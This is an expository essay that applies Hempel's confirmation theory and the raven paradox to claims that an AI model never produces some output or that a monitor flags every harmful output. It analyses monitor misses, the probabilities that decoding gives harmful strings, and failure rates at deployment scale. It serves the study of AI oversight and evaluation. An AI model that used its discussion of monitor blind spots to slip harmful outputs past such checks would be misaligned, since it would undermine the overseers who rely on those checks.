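# How passed tests support claims that an AI model never does something: confirmation by instances and Hempel's equivalence condition

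## What "the model never does this" claims, and what could count for or against it

Confirmation theory is the part of the philosophy of science that deals with how evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. Much of it grew out of the difficulty that scientists propose laws about every case of a kind, such as "all copper conducts electricity", but examine only some of the cases. People who assess the safety of AI systems face the same difficulty. A tester gives a language model (a program that generates text) a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and records what it produces. Developers and regulators often want to draw a far wider conclusion, such as that the model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, or that a safeguard catches every harmful output. These are universal claims, meaning claims about every case of a kind, but each test result covers a single case.

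Take a monitor, a system that reads a model's outputs and marks some of them as harmful. The outputs it marks are flagged and the rest are unflagged. Its developer asserts that every harmful output is flagged. Call this the monitor claim. A second claim concerns the model itself: no output of this model is X, where X stands for a particular string of text or for some unwanted kind of text. Logicians write both as universal conditionals, with an "if" part and a "then" part:

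- For every output: if it is harmful, then it is flagged.
- For every text: if it is an output of this model, then it is not X.

Every conditional has a contrapositive, which anyone can form by swapping the two parts and negating each. The contrapositives here are:

- For every output: if it is unflagged, then it is harmless.
- For every text: if it is X, then it is not an output of this model.

A universal conditional and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, meaning that they are true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, "every harmful output is flagged" and "every unflagged output is harmless" are both false if the monitor fails to flag a harmful output, and both true otherwise.

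Outputs therefore fall into four kinds, and just one of them contradicts the monitor claim.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A catch. Consistent with the claim. | A miss. Refutes the claim. |
| **Harmless** | A false alarm. Consistent with the claim. | Correctly left alone. Consistent with the claim. |

False alarms don't count against the monitor claim, however many there are. A monitor that flagged everything would satisfy the claim and be useless, and any monitor would satisfy it if the model happened to produce nothing harmful. The claim is therefore narrower than "this is a good monitor". Only a miss, meaning a harmful output the monitor didn't flag, could refute it. Misses are also the hardest cases to notice, because they are among the unflagged outputs, and finding them requires judging those outputs by some means other than the monitor.

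A catch is an instance of the monitor claim because it has the properties in both the "if" part and the "then" part. A harmless unflagged output is an instance of the contrapositive, which raises the question of whether it also supports the monitor claim. The same question is behind the raven paradox, in which a white shoe seems to be evidence that all ravens are black.

### One case can refute the claim, but no number can verify it

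*Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (Hempel, 1945) defines verification and refutation as logical relations between a hypothesis and a report of observations. A report verifies a hypothesis if the report entails it, and falsifies the hypothesis if the two are incompatible. Over an infinite domain, a purely universal hypothesis can therefore be falsified but not verified. One swan that is not white contradicts "all swans are white", but a report on any finite number of white swans doesn't rule out a swan of another colour. The reverse is true of existence claims such as "this model can produce X", which a single output verifies but no finite series of tests could disprove.

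The words "over an infinite domain" matter because some claims over finite domains can be verified. If the monitor claim covered only last March's outputs, and the logs were complete, reviewers could verify the claim by reading every output. But safety claims usually cover future uses too. Even a finite domain may be too large to check completely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on answers of at most 128 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^640 possible 128-token sequences.

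Refutation has a weakness too, because, as Hempel noted, an observation report refutes a hypothesis only for as long as people accept the report. He leaned towards the view that any report could later be withdrawn. To refute the claim about the monitor, a report must establish that an output was harmful and that the monitor didn't flag it. Anyone can check the log for a flag, but a human reviewer or another model has to judge whether the output was harmful, and a developer may dispute that judgement. Scientists similarly attribute awkward results to faulty measurement or to some auxiliary assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* counts this habit among the problems for Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting bold hypotheses. Still, both sides can examine a disputed output, which they can't do for the untested cases that prevent verification.

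### Two meanings of "confirmed"

Even if passed tests cannot verify a universal claim, they may still confirm it. But "confirm" has two meanings, which even specialists have confused. It can mean that the evidence makes the claim more probable than it was, or that the claim is highly probable given the evidence. Rudolf Carnap, who wrote the standard mid-century treatise on confirmation, used both. According to Fitelson and Hawthorne's *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, he acknowledged this in his second edition of 1962, after criticism from Popper. He called high probability "firmness".

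Evidence can easily confirm a hypothesis in one of these senses but not the other. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, considers the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads on all of 1,000 tosses. A head on the first toss doubles its probability, from 1 in 2^1000 to 1 in 2^999. This confirms the hypothesis in the first sense, but it is still almost certainly false. Evidence can also lower the probability of a hypothesis that remains probable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), a patient tests positive for a very rare disease. The result lowers the probability that the patient is healthy, but the patient may well still be more likely to be healthy than to have the disease.

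Here, to confirm a claim means to raise its probability, even slightly. This technical sense is weaker than the ordinary one. Maher points out that nobody would ordinarily say that a single toss landing heads confirms the hypothesis that a coin will land heads on all 1,000 tosses. Likewise, readers will take "testing confirmed that the model never does this" to mean much more than a small increase in probability.

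### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

How large the step is depends on a quantity called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a claim in the light of evidence:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

The bar means "given". The same formula holds for the claim's negation. Dividing one by the other removes P(evidence), the term that is usually hardest to estimate, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

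odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The evidence confirms the claim if this ratio is above 1, counts against the claim if it is below 1, and has no bearing on the claim if it is exactly 1.

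Suppose a tester thinks it 20% probable that the monitor flags every harmful output and, for simplicity, that the only alternative is that it misses each harmful output with probability 10%. The tester feeds the monitor one output that everyone agrees is harmful, and the monitor flags it. The probability of that result is 1 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The odds that the claim is true rise from 0.25 to about 0.28, and its probability rises from 20% to 21.7%. The test has therefore confirmed the claim, although the claim is still probably false. If the monitor had missed the output, the likelihood ratio would have been 0/0.1, and the odds would have dropped to zero. Under Bayes' rule, a claim is refuted in this way whenever the observed result would be impossible if the claim were true.

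A likelihood ratio also depends on background knowledge, meaning whatever the tester already takes as known. On Fitelson and Hawthorne's definition, evidence confirms a hypothesis relative to a body of background knowledge if adding the evidence to that body raises the hypothesis's probability. In Maher's example, one head confirms that a coin is double-headed if someone knows that both sides have the same face, but not if they know it is an ordinary coin. Similarly, the monitor's ratio of 1.11 would become 1 if the tester learned that the developer had put that very output on a list of texts the monitor always flags, because a flag would then be certain whether the monitor claim was true or false.

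### Why almost no output has a probability of exactly zero

The way language models produce text complicates the claim that no output of this model is X, because plain sampling gives every token a probability above zero. At each step the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, which then affects the scores for the next one. In plain sampling, a token's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, give the example of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. Operators can sharpen the distribution by first dividing the scores by a number called the temperature and setting it below 1. At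 a temperature of 0.5, the probability of token c falls to about 0.002, but it can't reach zero because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are all positive, so the product is positive too. Under plain sampling, and ignoring computer rounding, every string within the length limit therefore has some chance of appearing in answer to every prompt. That chance may be tiny. A string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10^-300. Still, "this model cannot output X" is literally false of the most carefully trained model and the most reckless one alike, regardless of how they behave, so the literal claim is a poor way to tell them apart.

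Some decoding methods do give some tokens zero probability. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, so the others have no chance. Truncated sampling cuts off the unlikely tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the rule, which gives tokens outside an allowed set probability 0 and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. In top-k sampling, the allowed set is the k most likely tokens. In top-p sampling, it is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With k = 2 in the three-token example, c becomes impossible at that step.

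Truncation excludes a string only if at least one of its tokens falls outside the allowed set at that step, and a harmful answer may contain no such token. Nazeri and colleagues tested this on small open models, with decoding restricted to the ten likeliest tokens. They asked for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, which is unsurprising from so few attempts. They then searched the tree of possible continuations for harmful ones and added up the exact probabilities of those they found, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm. At temperature 1, this bound was about 2 × 10^-14 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and, with a more openly malicious prompt, about 4 × 10^-7 for Llama 3.2 3B, or roughly one answer in 2.4 million. A keyword test is a crude measure of harm, but the result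 shows that truncation had not made the unwanted strings impossible.

A hard filter can ensure that a given string never reaches a user by deleting any output that contains it. The claim that the string never appears is then true of the model and filter together. This works only for outputs that someone can specify in advance as a list or a pattern, and Nazeri and colleagues observe that listing every harmful response is not feasible.

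### Three things "never" can mean

Since the literal reading fails so easily, someone who says a model never outputs X may well mean one of three other things, and the same evidence bears differently on each.

"Never" can mean that X is *impossible*, so that its probability is exactly zero whatever the prompt. One occurrence would refute this claim, and no run of passed tests comes close to establishing it. Establishing it would take a proof, based on the decoding rule or the filter, that X cannot get through.

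"The model never does this" can mean that X is *rarer than a stated rate*. Let θ, the failure rate, be the probability that one use of the model, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, produces X. The claim is then that θ is below some figure, such as one in a million. The distribution is part of the claim, because the same model will have different failure rates among schoolchildren asking for homework help and people trying to break it. This is not a universal claim, so the asymmetry between refuting and verifying no longer holds. A statistical hypothesis like this does not entail any particular observation, so a single X lowers its probability without contradicting it. Passed tests can put an upper limit on θ, but never a limit of zero.

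Or it can mean *not once in N uses*, where N might be all the uses the model will have before its developer retires it. This is again a universal claim, but over a finite domain, and one occurrence refutes it. A complete and accurate review after the last use would verify it, but too late to inform the decision to release the model. Before release, the claim has only a probability, which is (1 − θ)^N if the uses are independent and share the same failure rate θ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, in which each query has its own probability of eliciting the behaviour. The probability of at least one occurrence is then 1 minus the product of the queries' probabilities of not eliciting it.

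The more a model with a low failure rate is used, the more likely it is to fail at least once. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing a failure is about 0.1% in a test of 1,000 uses and about 63% over a million uses. Over a billion uses, the expected number of failures is 1,000. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. A model with a failure rate below one in a million could therefore still produce X on its first morning in use. If X is an occasional rude word, that may be tolerable, and a claim about the rate is enough. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the case that concerns Jones and colleagues most, the claim that matters is "not once".

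## Hempel's argument from positive instances to the raven paradox

Most people would say that a universal claim gains support from its instances, that counterexamples refute it and that everything else is irrelevant to it. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, found an explicit statement of this rule in the work of the French philosopher Jean Nicod. He called it Nicod's criterion, although he thought that many other people had tacitly relied on it. For a claim of the form "every F is G", the criterion has three parts:

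- A thing that is F and G confirms the claim.
- A thing that is F but not G disconfirms it.
- A thing that is not F is neutral, whether or not it is G.

Nicod wrote about facts that affect the probability of a law. Hempel instead looked for a yes-or-no relation between a report of observations and a hypothesis. He hoped to define it by logical form alone, as logicians define valid deduction. When Hempel writes "confirm", he means this relation, not a rise in probability.

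### Why the verdict depends on the wording

Hempel applied the criterion to "all ravens are black" and to its contrapositive, "all non-black things are non-ravens". He imagined four objects, one for each combination of the two properties.

| Object | "All ravens are black" | "All non-black things are non-ravens" |
|---|---|---|
| a: a black raven | Confirms | Neutral |
| b: a raven that is not black | Disconfirms | Disconfirms |
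| c: a black thing that is not a raven | Neutral | Neutral |
| d: neither black nor a raven | Neutral | Confirms |

Objects a and d each confirm one of the sentences and are neutral towards the other. Yet the two sentences are logically equivalent, so Nicod's criterion makes the evidence for a claim depend on the claim's wording.

Hempel then reworded "all ravens are black" as "anything that is a raven and not black both is and is not a raven", which no object can confirm by Nicod's criterion. The two sentences are equivalent because nothing can both be and not be a raven, so the second also denies that there are any non-black ravens. A non-black raven would refute it, but it can't have an instance, because an instance would need a contradictory property. The same rewording works on every universal conditional. A critic of the monitor could rephrase its developer's claim as "every output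 that is harmful and unflagged both is and is not harmful", and by the same criterion no test result could then support it.

The criterion also covers only universal conditionals, so it can't be used to judge evidence for "there is life on other stars", or for claims that mix "every" with "some", such as "for every harmful request, some wording gets it past the monitor".

Nicod's criterion can even count a refutation as support when a hypothesis is about pairs of things. Hempel's example uses an unnamed relation, which we can take to be liking. The hypothesis is that whenever two people x and y don't both like each other, x likes y and y doesn't like x. Suppose Ann likes Bob but Bob doesn't like Ann. With Ann as x and Bob as y, the pair fits both the "if" part and the "then" part, so Nicod's criterion counts it as confirming. But the hypothesis also covers the pair with Bob as x and Ann as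 y, which would require Bob to like Ann. He doesn't, so the pair refutes the hypothesis, which is true only if everyone likes everyone else.

### The case for the equivalence condition

Hempel concluded that any acceptable account of confirmation must meet what he called the equivalence condition: whatever confirms or disconfirms one of two logically equivalent sentences does the same to the other. A few philosophers have since denied this, but according to Fitelson and Hawthorne, almost all early commentators on the raven paradox saw nothing wrong with it.

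Hempel gave two arguments for the equivalence condition. The first is that without it, whether data support a hypothesis could depend on how the hypothesis is worded, which he found absurd. The second, to which he gave more weight, is based on how scientists use hypotheses. To predict an event, a scientist deduces a description of it from premises that include the hypothesis. A valid deduction stays valid when a premise is replaced with an equivalent sentence, so scientists use whichever wording is most convenient.

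Suppose an ornithologist has seen hundreds of black ravens and has no other relevant evidence. By Nicod's criterion, she has plenty of support for "all ravens are black" and none for its contrapositive, "all non-black things are non-ravens". She may therefore predict that the next raven will be black. But if she sees something white in a tree, she may not use the contrapositive to predict that it isn't a raven, even though she could deduce the same prediction from "all ravens are black". Under the criterion, she would both accept and reject that prediction on the same evidence.

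### The derivation, for ravens and for the monitor

If the equivalence condition holds, an object can confirm "every F is G" without being both F and G. Hempel still thought that being both was enough to confirm it, at least for claims about single objects rather than pairs. The paradox needs only these two assumptions:

1. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of "all non-black things are non-ravens" and confirms it.
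2. "All non-black things are non-ravens" is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black".
3. By the equivalence condition, the white shoe confirms "all ravens are black".

The same goes for Hempel's own examples, a red pencil, a green leaf and a yellow cow. Hempel then derived a stronger result from another equivalent sentence, "anything that is or is not a raven is either not a raven or black". Everything is or is not a raven, so any object that is either not a raven or black confirms the sentence. A lump of coal therefore confirms "all ravens are black" just as the shoe does. Of the four objects in the table, only the non-black raven now fails to confirm the claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* concludes that no neutral cases remain.

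The same argument applies to the claim that the monitor flags every harmful output. A bread recipe that the monitor left unflagged is an instance of "every unflagged output is harmless", which is equivalent to that claim, so by the equivalence condition the recipe confirms it. If the developer uses the longer wording ("every output that is or is not harmful is either harmless or flagged"), a false alarm confirms the claim too. If people use a model mainly for recipes and travel tips, its developer could therefore collect millions of confirming cases before the monitor had checked a single harmful output.

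The philosopher C. H. Whiteley (1945) tried to avoid the paradox by denying that an instance of a claim is always evidence for it. He argued that a series of black ravens is evidence that all ravens are black, but that no number of non-black non-ravens is, because "non-black" and "non-raven" are negative conditions. Hempel replied in *A Note on the Paradoxes of Confirmation* (1946) that being negative is a feature of words, not of properties. If someone coined single words for non-black things and for non-ravens, "all ravens are black" would need negations when stated in those words. Similarly, if we call the monitor's unflagged outputs "cleared" and harmless ones "safe", the contrapositive becomes "every cleared output is safe", which sounds no more negative than the original claim. Whiteley also held that a single black raven is no evidence. Hempel answered that one raven and a series of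 them differ only in degree, so if the series can confirm the claim, a single raven must be able to as well.

### Two repairs that Hempel rejected

The paradox may come from how logicians read "all ravens are black". In modern logic, "all mermaids are green" is true because there are no mermaids, whereas in everyday speech "all ravens are black" suggests that ravens exist. Hempel considered stating such existence claims explicitly. The claim would become "all ravens are black, and there are ravens", and its counterpart "all non-black things are non-ravens, and there are non-black things". These are not equivalent, so the white shoe would confirm only the second, and the paradox would disappear.

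Hempel objected that scientists do treat such pairs as equivalent. A chemist uses "all sodium salts burn yellow" and "whatever does not burn yellow is not a sodium salt" interchangeably. It may also be unclear what the extra clause should assert. For the hypothesis that anyone who has a positive skin reaction after an injection of a certain substance has diphtheria, the clause could assert that there are people, that some people have had the injection, or that some have reacted to it. And some hypotheses concern conditions that may never arise, such as the extreme conditions that astrophysicists reason about. Similarly, a developer may want to assert that the monitor flags all instructions for making a nerve agent, while hoping that the model never writes any. With an existence clause, the assertion would be false if the model never wrote any.

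Hempel did grant that the clause may explain some people's reactions, a suggestion he credited to his collaborator Paul Oppenheim. Someone who insists that white shoes are irrelevant may have the stronger claim in mind, in which case they should state it in full.

The other repair leaves the sentence alone but attaches a "field of application" to it, such as the class of ravens, and counts only members of that class as confirming. Hempel objected that scientists never state such fields, that they transform and combine hypotheses without keeping track of them, and that any choice of field would be partly arbitrary. The field also cannot be the class named in the "if" part, because people apply hypotheses to things they do not know to be in that class. Chemists apply the law that sodium salts turn a flame yellow to substances of unknown composition. If the flame does not turn yellow, they conclude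 that the substance contains no sodium salt. Operators apply the monitor claim in the same way when they release unflagged outputs that nobody has read, since they do not know those outputs to be harmful.

The feeling that "all ravens are black" is about ravens may have another explanation. According to Peden (2019), in *A Conciliatory Answer to the Paradox of the Ravens*, someone who asserts that all ravens are black usually also suggests that one can reliably predict that a raven will be black. The contrapositive instead suggests that one can reliably predict that a non-black thing will not be a raven. If the universal claim is slightly false, one kind of prediction can be much more reliable than the other.

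Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of the harmful ones and nothing else. The prediction that a harmful output will be flagged is right 90% of the time, and the prediction that an unflagged output is harmless is right 99.999% of the time. If the monitor had flagged nothing, the prediction about unflagged outputs would still have been right 99.99% of the time, so a developer who quotes this kind of figure is mostly reporting how rare harmful outputs are.

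### The two flame tests

Hempel kept both assumptions and the ordinary reading of the sentence, so he accepted the conclusion. He argued that white shoes do confirm that all ravens are black, and that the appearance of paradox is a "psychological illusion" with two sources.

The claim that all ravens are black rules out non-black ravens anywhere, so every object either conforms to it or violates it, and a white shoe conforms. This seems paradoxical partly because people think the claim concerns only ravens, which may be all they care about.

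The other source is background knowledge, an idea Hempel owed to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose someone defends "all sodium salts burn yellow" by holding pure ice in a colourless flame and reporting that the flame did not turn yellow. The ice is an instance of "whatever does not burn yellow is not a sodium salt", so by the equivalence condition it should confirm the law, which seems absurd. Now suppose a chemist holds an unidentified substance in the flame, sees no yellow, then analyses the substance and finds no sodium salt in it. Hempel thought everyone would agree that this supports the law.

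Both experiments end with an object that does not burn yellow and is not a sodium salt, but they differ in what the experimenter knew beforehand. The experimenter already knew that ice contains no sodium salt, so the law was compatible with either a yellow or a colourless flame, and the outcome could not test the law. But the analysis of the unknown substance might have revealed a sodium salt and refuted the law. Sprenger (2020), in *Hempel and Confirmation Theory*, gives a similar example with a grey bird that looks like a raven. Until a genetic test shows that the bird is a kind of crow, it might be a counterexample to "all ravens are black".

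Hempel advised judging the evidence as if nothing else were known, which he called a "methodological fiction". If the evidence is only that an object did not turn the flame yellow and is not a sodium salt, it confirms the law, even if the object is in fact ice.

The experiment with the ice corresponds to writing a harmless bread recipe, feeding it to the monitor and noting that the monitor doesn't flag it. A flag would have been a false alarm, which the monitor claim allows. The experiment with the unknown substance corresponds to giving a reviewer an unflagged output that nobody has assessed. If the reviewer finds it harmful, it is a miss and refutes the claim.

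Fitelson and Hawthorne note that there are four cases of this kind, depending on which fact comes first. For the monitor they are:

| Already known about the output | What the tester then checks | Result that would refute the monitor claim |
|---|---|---|
| It is harmful | Whether the monitor flags it | No flag |
| It is unflagged | Whether it is harmful | Harmful |
| It is harmless | Whether the monitor flags it | None |
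| It is flagged | Whether it is harmful | None |

Hempel extended his answer to the odder result that any black object confirms "all ravens are black". If someone's only evidence is a single black object, it supports the hypothesis that all objects are black, and so also the weaker hypothesis that all ravens are black. Hempel thought this sounds ridiculous only because everyone knows that not all objects are black. By the same reasoning, a single harmless output supports the hypothesis that all of the model's outputs are harmless, from which the monitor claim follows trivially. This support depends entirely on the model's good behaviour, so it would be just as strong if the monitor were switched off.

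### The satisfaction criterion

In his second paper of 1945, Hempel set out conditions that a definition of confirmation should meet and constructed a definition to satisfy them. Under the entailment condition, a report confirms whatever it entails, so "this bird is black" confirms "this bird is black or grey". Under the consequence condition, a report that confirms every sentence in a set also confirms everything that follows logically from the set. The equivalence condition follows from the consequence condition, because equivalent sentences follow from each other, so a report that confirms one must confirm the other.

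Hempel rejected the reverse rule, that evidence for a hypothesis confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. This rule may seem as natural as the consequence condition, since astronomers count evidence for Kepler's laws of planetary motion as evidence for Newton's theory of gravitation. But Hempel showed that a theory with both of these rules and the entailment condition is worthless, because it lets any report confirm any hypothesis. For example, the report "this is a raven" confirms itself by the entailment condition. By the reverse rule, it also confirms the stronger statement "this is a raven, and springs stretch in proportion to the force on them". By the consequence condition, it then confirms the law about springs.

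Hempel added a consistency condition, under which a report that does not contradict itself never confirms two hypotheses that contradict each other. He saw that this was open to challenge, since different curves can fit the same measurements. Sprenger reports that Hempel later admitted the condition might be too strong.

Hempel's definition of confirmation is called the satisfaction criterion. It uses the "development" of a hypothesis for the objects mentioned in a report, which is what the hypothesis would amount to if only those objects existed. A report directly confirms a hypothesis if it entails that development, and it also confirms whatever follows from hypotheses that it directly confirms.

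Suppose a report covers three outputs. Output 1 is harmful and flagged, output 2 is harmless and flagged, and output 3 is harmless and unflagged. If these were the only outputs, the monitor claim would mean that each of the three is flagged if it is harmful. The report entails this, so it confirms the claim.

Unlike Nicod's criterion, this one gives the same result for equivalent sentences, and it also applies to claims that mix "every" and "some". For example, a report on two people confirms "everybody likes somebody" if it shows that each of them likes at least one of the two. The criterion also yields the paradoxical result. A report on output 3 alone confirms the monitor claim if that output is harmless, because "if output 3 is harmful then it is flagged" is true of any harmless output.

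### Learning two facts together, or one after the other

The satisfaction criterion conflicts with Hempel's answer about the ice. In *The Paradox of Confirmation*, Fitelson (2006) distinguishes two claims that Hempel wanted to keep apart. The first is that learning that an object is neither black nor a raven confirms that all ravens are black, when the observer knew nothing about the object beforehand. The second is that learning that an object is not black confirms the same hypothesis when the observer already knew that the object was not a raven. Hempel accepted the first claim and rejected the second, and Fitelson thinks he was right, or nearly so, about both.

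But Hempel's formal theory cannot distinguish them. Under the theory, evidence confirms a hypothesis relative to background knowledge if the evidence and the background together entail the hypothesis's development. Adding premises never invalidates a deductive entailment, so a report that confirms a hypothesis when nothing else is known must still confirm it once the observer knows that the object is not a raven.

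Sprenger shows the problem by pointing out that "This is not a raven" entails "if this is a raven, then it is black", and still does when we add that the thing is white. Under the theory, the colour of a known non-raven therefore counts as confirming, and by the same rule so does the test on the ice. As far as Fitelson knew, he and Hawthorne were the first to point out this contradiction in print, some sixty years after Hempel's papers.

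Conditional probability supplies the missing distinction. Let H be "all ravens are black", and let "confirm" mean "raise the probability" again. Hempel's two claims become different inequalities:

- Nothing known beforehand: P(H | not black and not a raven) > P(H)
- Already known not to be a raven: P(H | not black and not a raven) > P(H | not a raven)

The two inequalities have the same left-hand side but different starting points, so one can be true while the other is false. Fitelson and Hawthorne report a proof by Patrick Maher that, for a class of probability functions modelled on Carnap's, the two sides of the inequality for the known non-raven are equal. Under these functions, the colour of a known non-raven has no bearing on the colour of ravens, as Hempel had thought.

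Some of Hempel's conditions fail under this new meaning of "confirm". Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and reports that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. The consequence condition fails because the report confirms "it is the ace of spades" but not "it is an ace", even though the first claim entails the second. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* points out that the consistency condition fails too, because the report also confirms "it is the ace of clubs", which contradicts "it is the ace of spades". The equivalence condition still holds, because logically equivalent claims always have the same probability.

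A toy case shows the two starting points at work. Imagine that a model will produce only two outputs, and that each is equally likely to be a catch, a miss, a false alarm or a harmless output left alone, independently of the other. The monitor claim is true if neither output is a miss. Its probability depends as follows on what a tester has learned about output 1:

| Learned about output 1 | Probability of the monitor claim |
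|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 × 3/4 = 56.25% |
| It is harmless | 1 × 3/4 = 75% |
| It is unflagged | 1/2 × 3/4 = 37.5% |
| It is harmless and unflagged | 1 × 3/4 = 75% |

A tester who learns both facts at once moves from 56.25% to 75%. A tester who already knows that the output is harmless starts at 75%, and learning that it is unflagged changes nothing, as with the ice. A tester who knows only that the output is unflagged starts at 37.5%, because the output may well be a miss, and moves to 75% when a reviewer finds it harmless.

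The rise from 56.25% to 75% comes entirely from ruling out output 1 as a possible counterexample. Fitelson explains in the same way why a non-black non-raven might confirm that all ravens are black. The tester has learned nothing about output 2, which still has a 1 in 4 chance of being a miss. Under other starting probabilities, learning both facts at once may raise the probability of the claim by less, or not at all. So anyone who wants to count an output recorded as "harmless, unflagged" as evidence for the monitor needs to find out which of those facts the tester knew first.

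## Objections to Nicod's criterion and to the equivalence condition

Anyone who denies that a white shoe is evidence about ravens must reject either Hempel's assumption that instances confirm a universal claim or his equivalence condition. The equivalence condition always holds if "confirm" means "raise the probability", so its critics need another meaning of "confirm" or another logic. Under the same definition, a simple example with birds refutes the assumption about instances.

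### Quine's restriction to natural kinds

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) kept the equivalence condition but restricted the kinds of property whose instances count as evidence. He used Goodman's word "projectible" for a property whose presence in observed cases is a reason to expect it in unobserved ones. He held that "raven" and "black" are projectible, but that the complement of a projectible property need not be. Non-black things include snow, blood and grass, which do not resemble one another in colour as black things do.

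On this view, a black raven confirms "all ravens are black" and so, by the equivalence condition, also confirms "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf confirms neither, because it is an instance only of the second sentence, and the properties in that sentence, being non-black and being a non-raven, do not project. Fitelson adds that, for Quine, a non-raven does not even confirm "everything is a non-raven", which blocks Hempel's other argument for the paradoxical conclusion.

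Quine's restriction need not exclude the unflagged bread recipe, even though "unflagged" and "harmless" are also complements, because they are complements within a much narrower class. The non-ravens include almost everything in the universe, whereas the unflagged outputs are all texts that one model wrote and one monitor let through. People also have good reason to project harmlessness. If a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen outputs of a cooking assistant and finds them all harmless, the reviewer can sensibly expect the next one to be harmless too.

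If anything, "harmful" is the more miscellaneous property, since malware, slurs and instructions for making poison have little in common except that they can hurt someone. A strict reading of "natural kind" might therefore exclude the catches as well as the recipes, and then no output could confirm the monitor claim as an instance of it. A looser reading that includes "harmful" would probably include "harmless" too. On either reading, the restriction separates the two kinds of evidence less neatly than it separates ravens from shoes.

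### A black raven that counts against "all ravens are black"

The statistician I. J. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, attacked the assumption about instances without any appeal to contrapositives or unnatural properties. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. (Good wrote of crows, but ravens will do.)

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black ravens | 100 | 1,000 |
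| White ravens | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a random bird is a black raven | About 0.01% | About 0.1% |

Suppose our world is either World 1, where all ravens are black, or World 2, where not all are. Black ravens make up 100 of the 1,000,100 birds in World 1 and 1,000 of the 1,001,001 birds in World 2. Someone picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black raven. The likelihood ratio for "all ravens are black" is about one tenth, so the odds of the claim fall about tenfold. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black drops from 50% to about 9%, even though the bird is an instance of the claim.

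Good also explained why instances still seem to support a claim. The evidence has two parts, and their likelihood ratios multiply. The first is that the bird is a raven, which is about ten times as probable in World 2, giving a ratio of about 0.1. The second is that this raven is black, which is certain in World 1 and has a probability of 1,000/1,001 in World 2, giving a ratio of about 1.001. Learning that a known raven is black can never count against "all ravens are black", because the claim makes that result certain. In this example, however, learning that a random bird is a raven counts against the claim far more strongly than the bird's colour counts in its favour.

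The same thing can happen when an operator looks through a model's logs. For example, a log might contain ten million outputs, checked by a monitor that misses each harmful output with a probability of one in a thousand, independently of the others. The operator thinks the log is equally likely to contain 100 or 10,000 harmful outputs. The probability that the monitor flagged them all is about 90% if there are 100 and about 0.005% if there are 10,000. Overall, the claim that the monitor flagged every harmful output has a probability of about 45%.

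The operator now picks an output at random and finds that it is harmful and flagged. That result is 100 times as likely if the log contains 10,000 harmful outputs as if it contains 100, so the probability of the smaller number falls from 50% to about 1%. The probability that the monitor flagged every harmful output therefore falls from 45% to about 0.9%. The monitor succeeded on this output, but the result shows that the model produces harmful outputs often and that the monitor has almost certainly missed some.

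A tester who writes a harmful output and feeds it to the monitor avoids this problem, because the result is not evidence of how often the model produces harmful outputs. The test is like checking the colour of a bird already known to be a raven. A developer who announces that the monitor caught 4,000 harmful outputs last month gives evidence both of how often the model produces them and of whether the monitor catches them, and the figure may well be evidence against the claim that the monitor caught them all.

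### Hempel's reply, and a newborn baby

Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, answered that Good had changed the evidence. Besides knowing that a certain bird is a black raven, the observer in Good's example knows the bird populations of two possible worlds and how the bird was chosen. Hempel found it obvious that a larger body of evidence can count against a claim even if it includes an instance. For example, "c is a black crow, and d is a crow that is not black" includes an instance of "all crows are black" but refutes it. His assumption covered only a report of an instance considered by itself, and he thought it "undeniable" that such a report supports the claim.

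Nicod's rule about instances therefore needs a clause about background knowledge. Fitelson and Hawthorne distinguish four versions, in which an instance confirms a universal claim relative to:

- at least one possible body of background knowledge;
- the knowledge we actually have;
- no empirical knowledge at all;
- every possible body of background knowledge.

The version about at least one possible body of background knowledge is too weak to be useful, because the background could include the statement "if this object is an instance, then the claim is true". Good's example refutes the version about every possible body of background knowledge. Hempel defended the version about no empirical knowledge. But a tester always knows something about the model, the monitor and how the outputs were obtained, so even a successful defence of that version would not show whether a catch in an actual test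 confirms anything.

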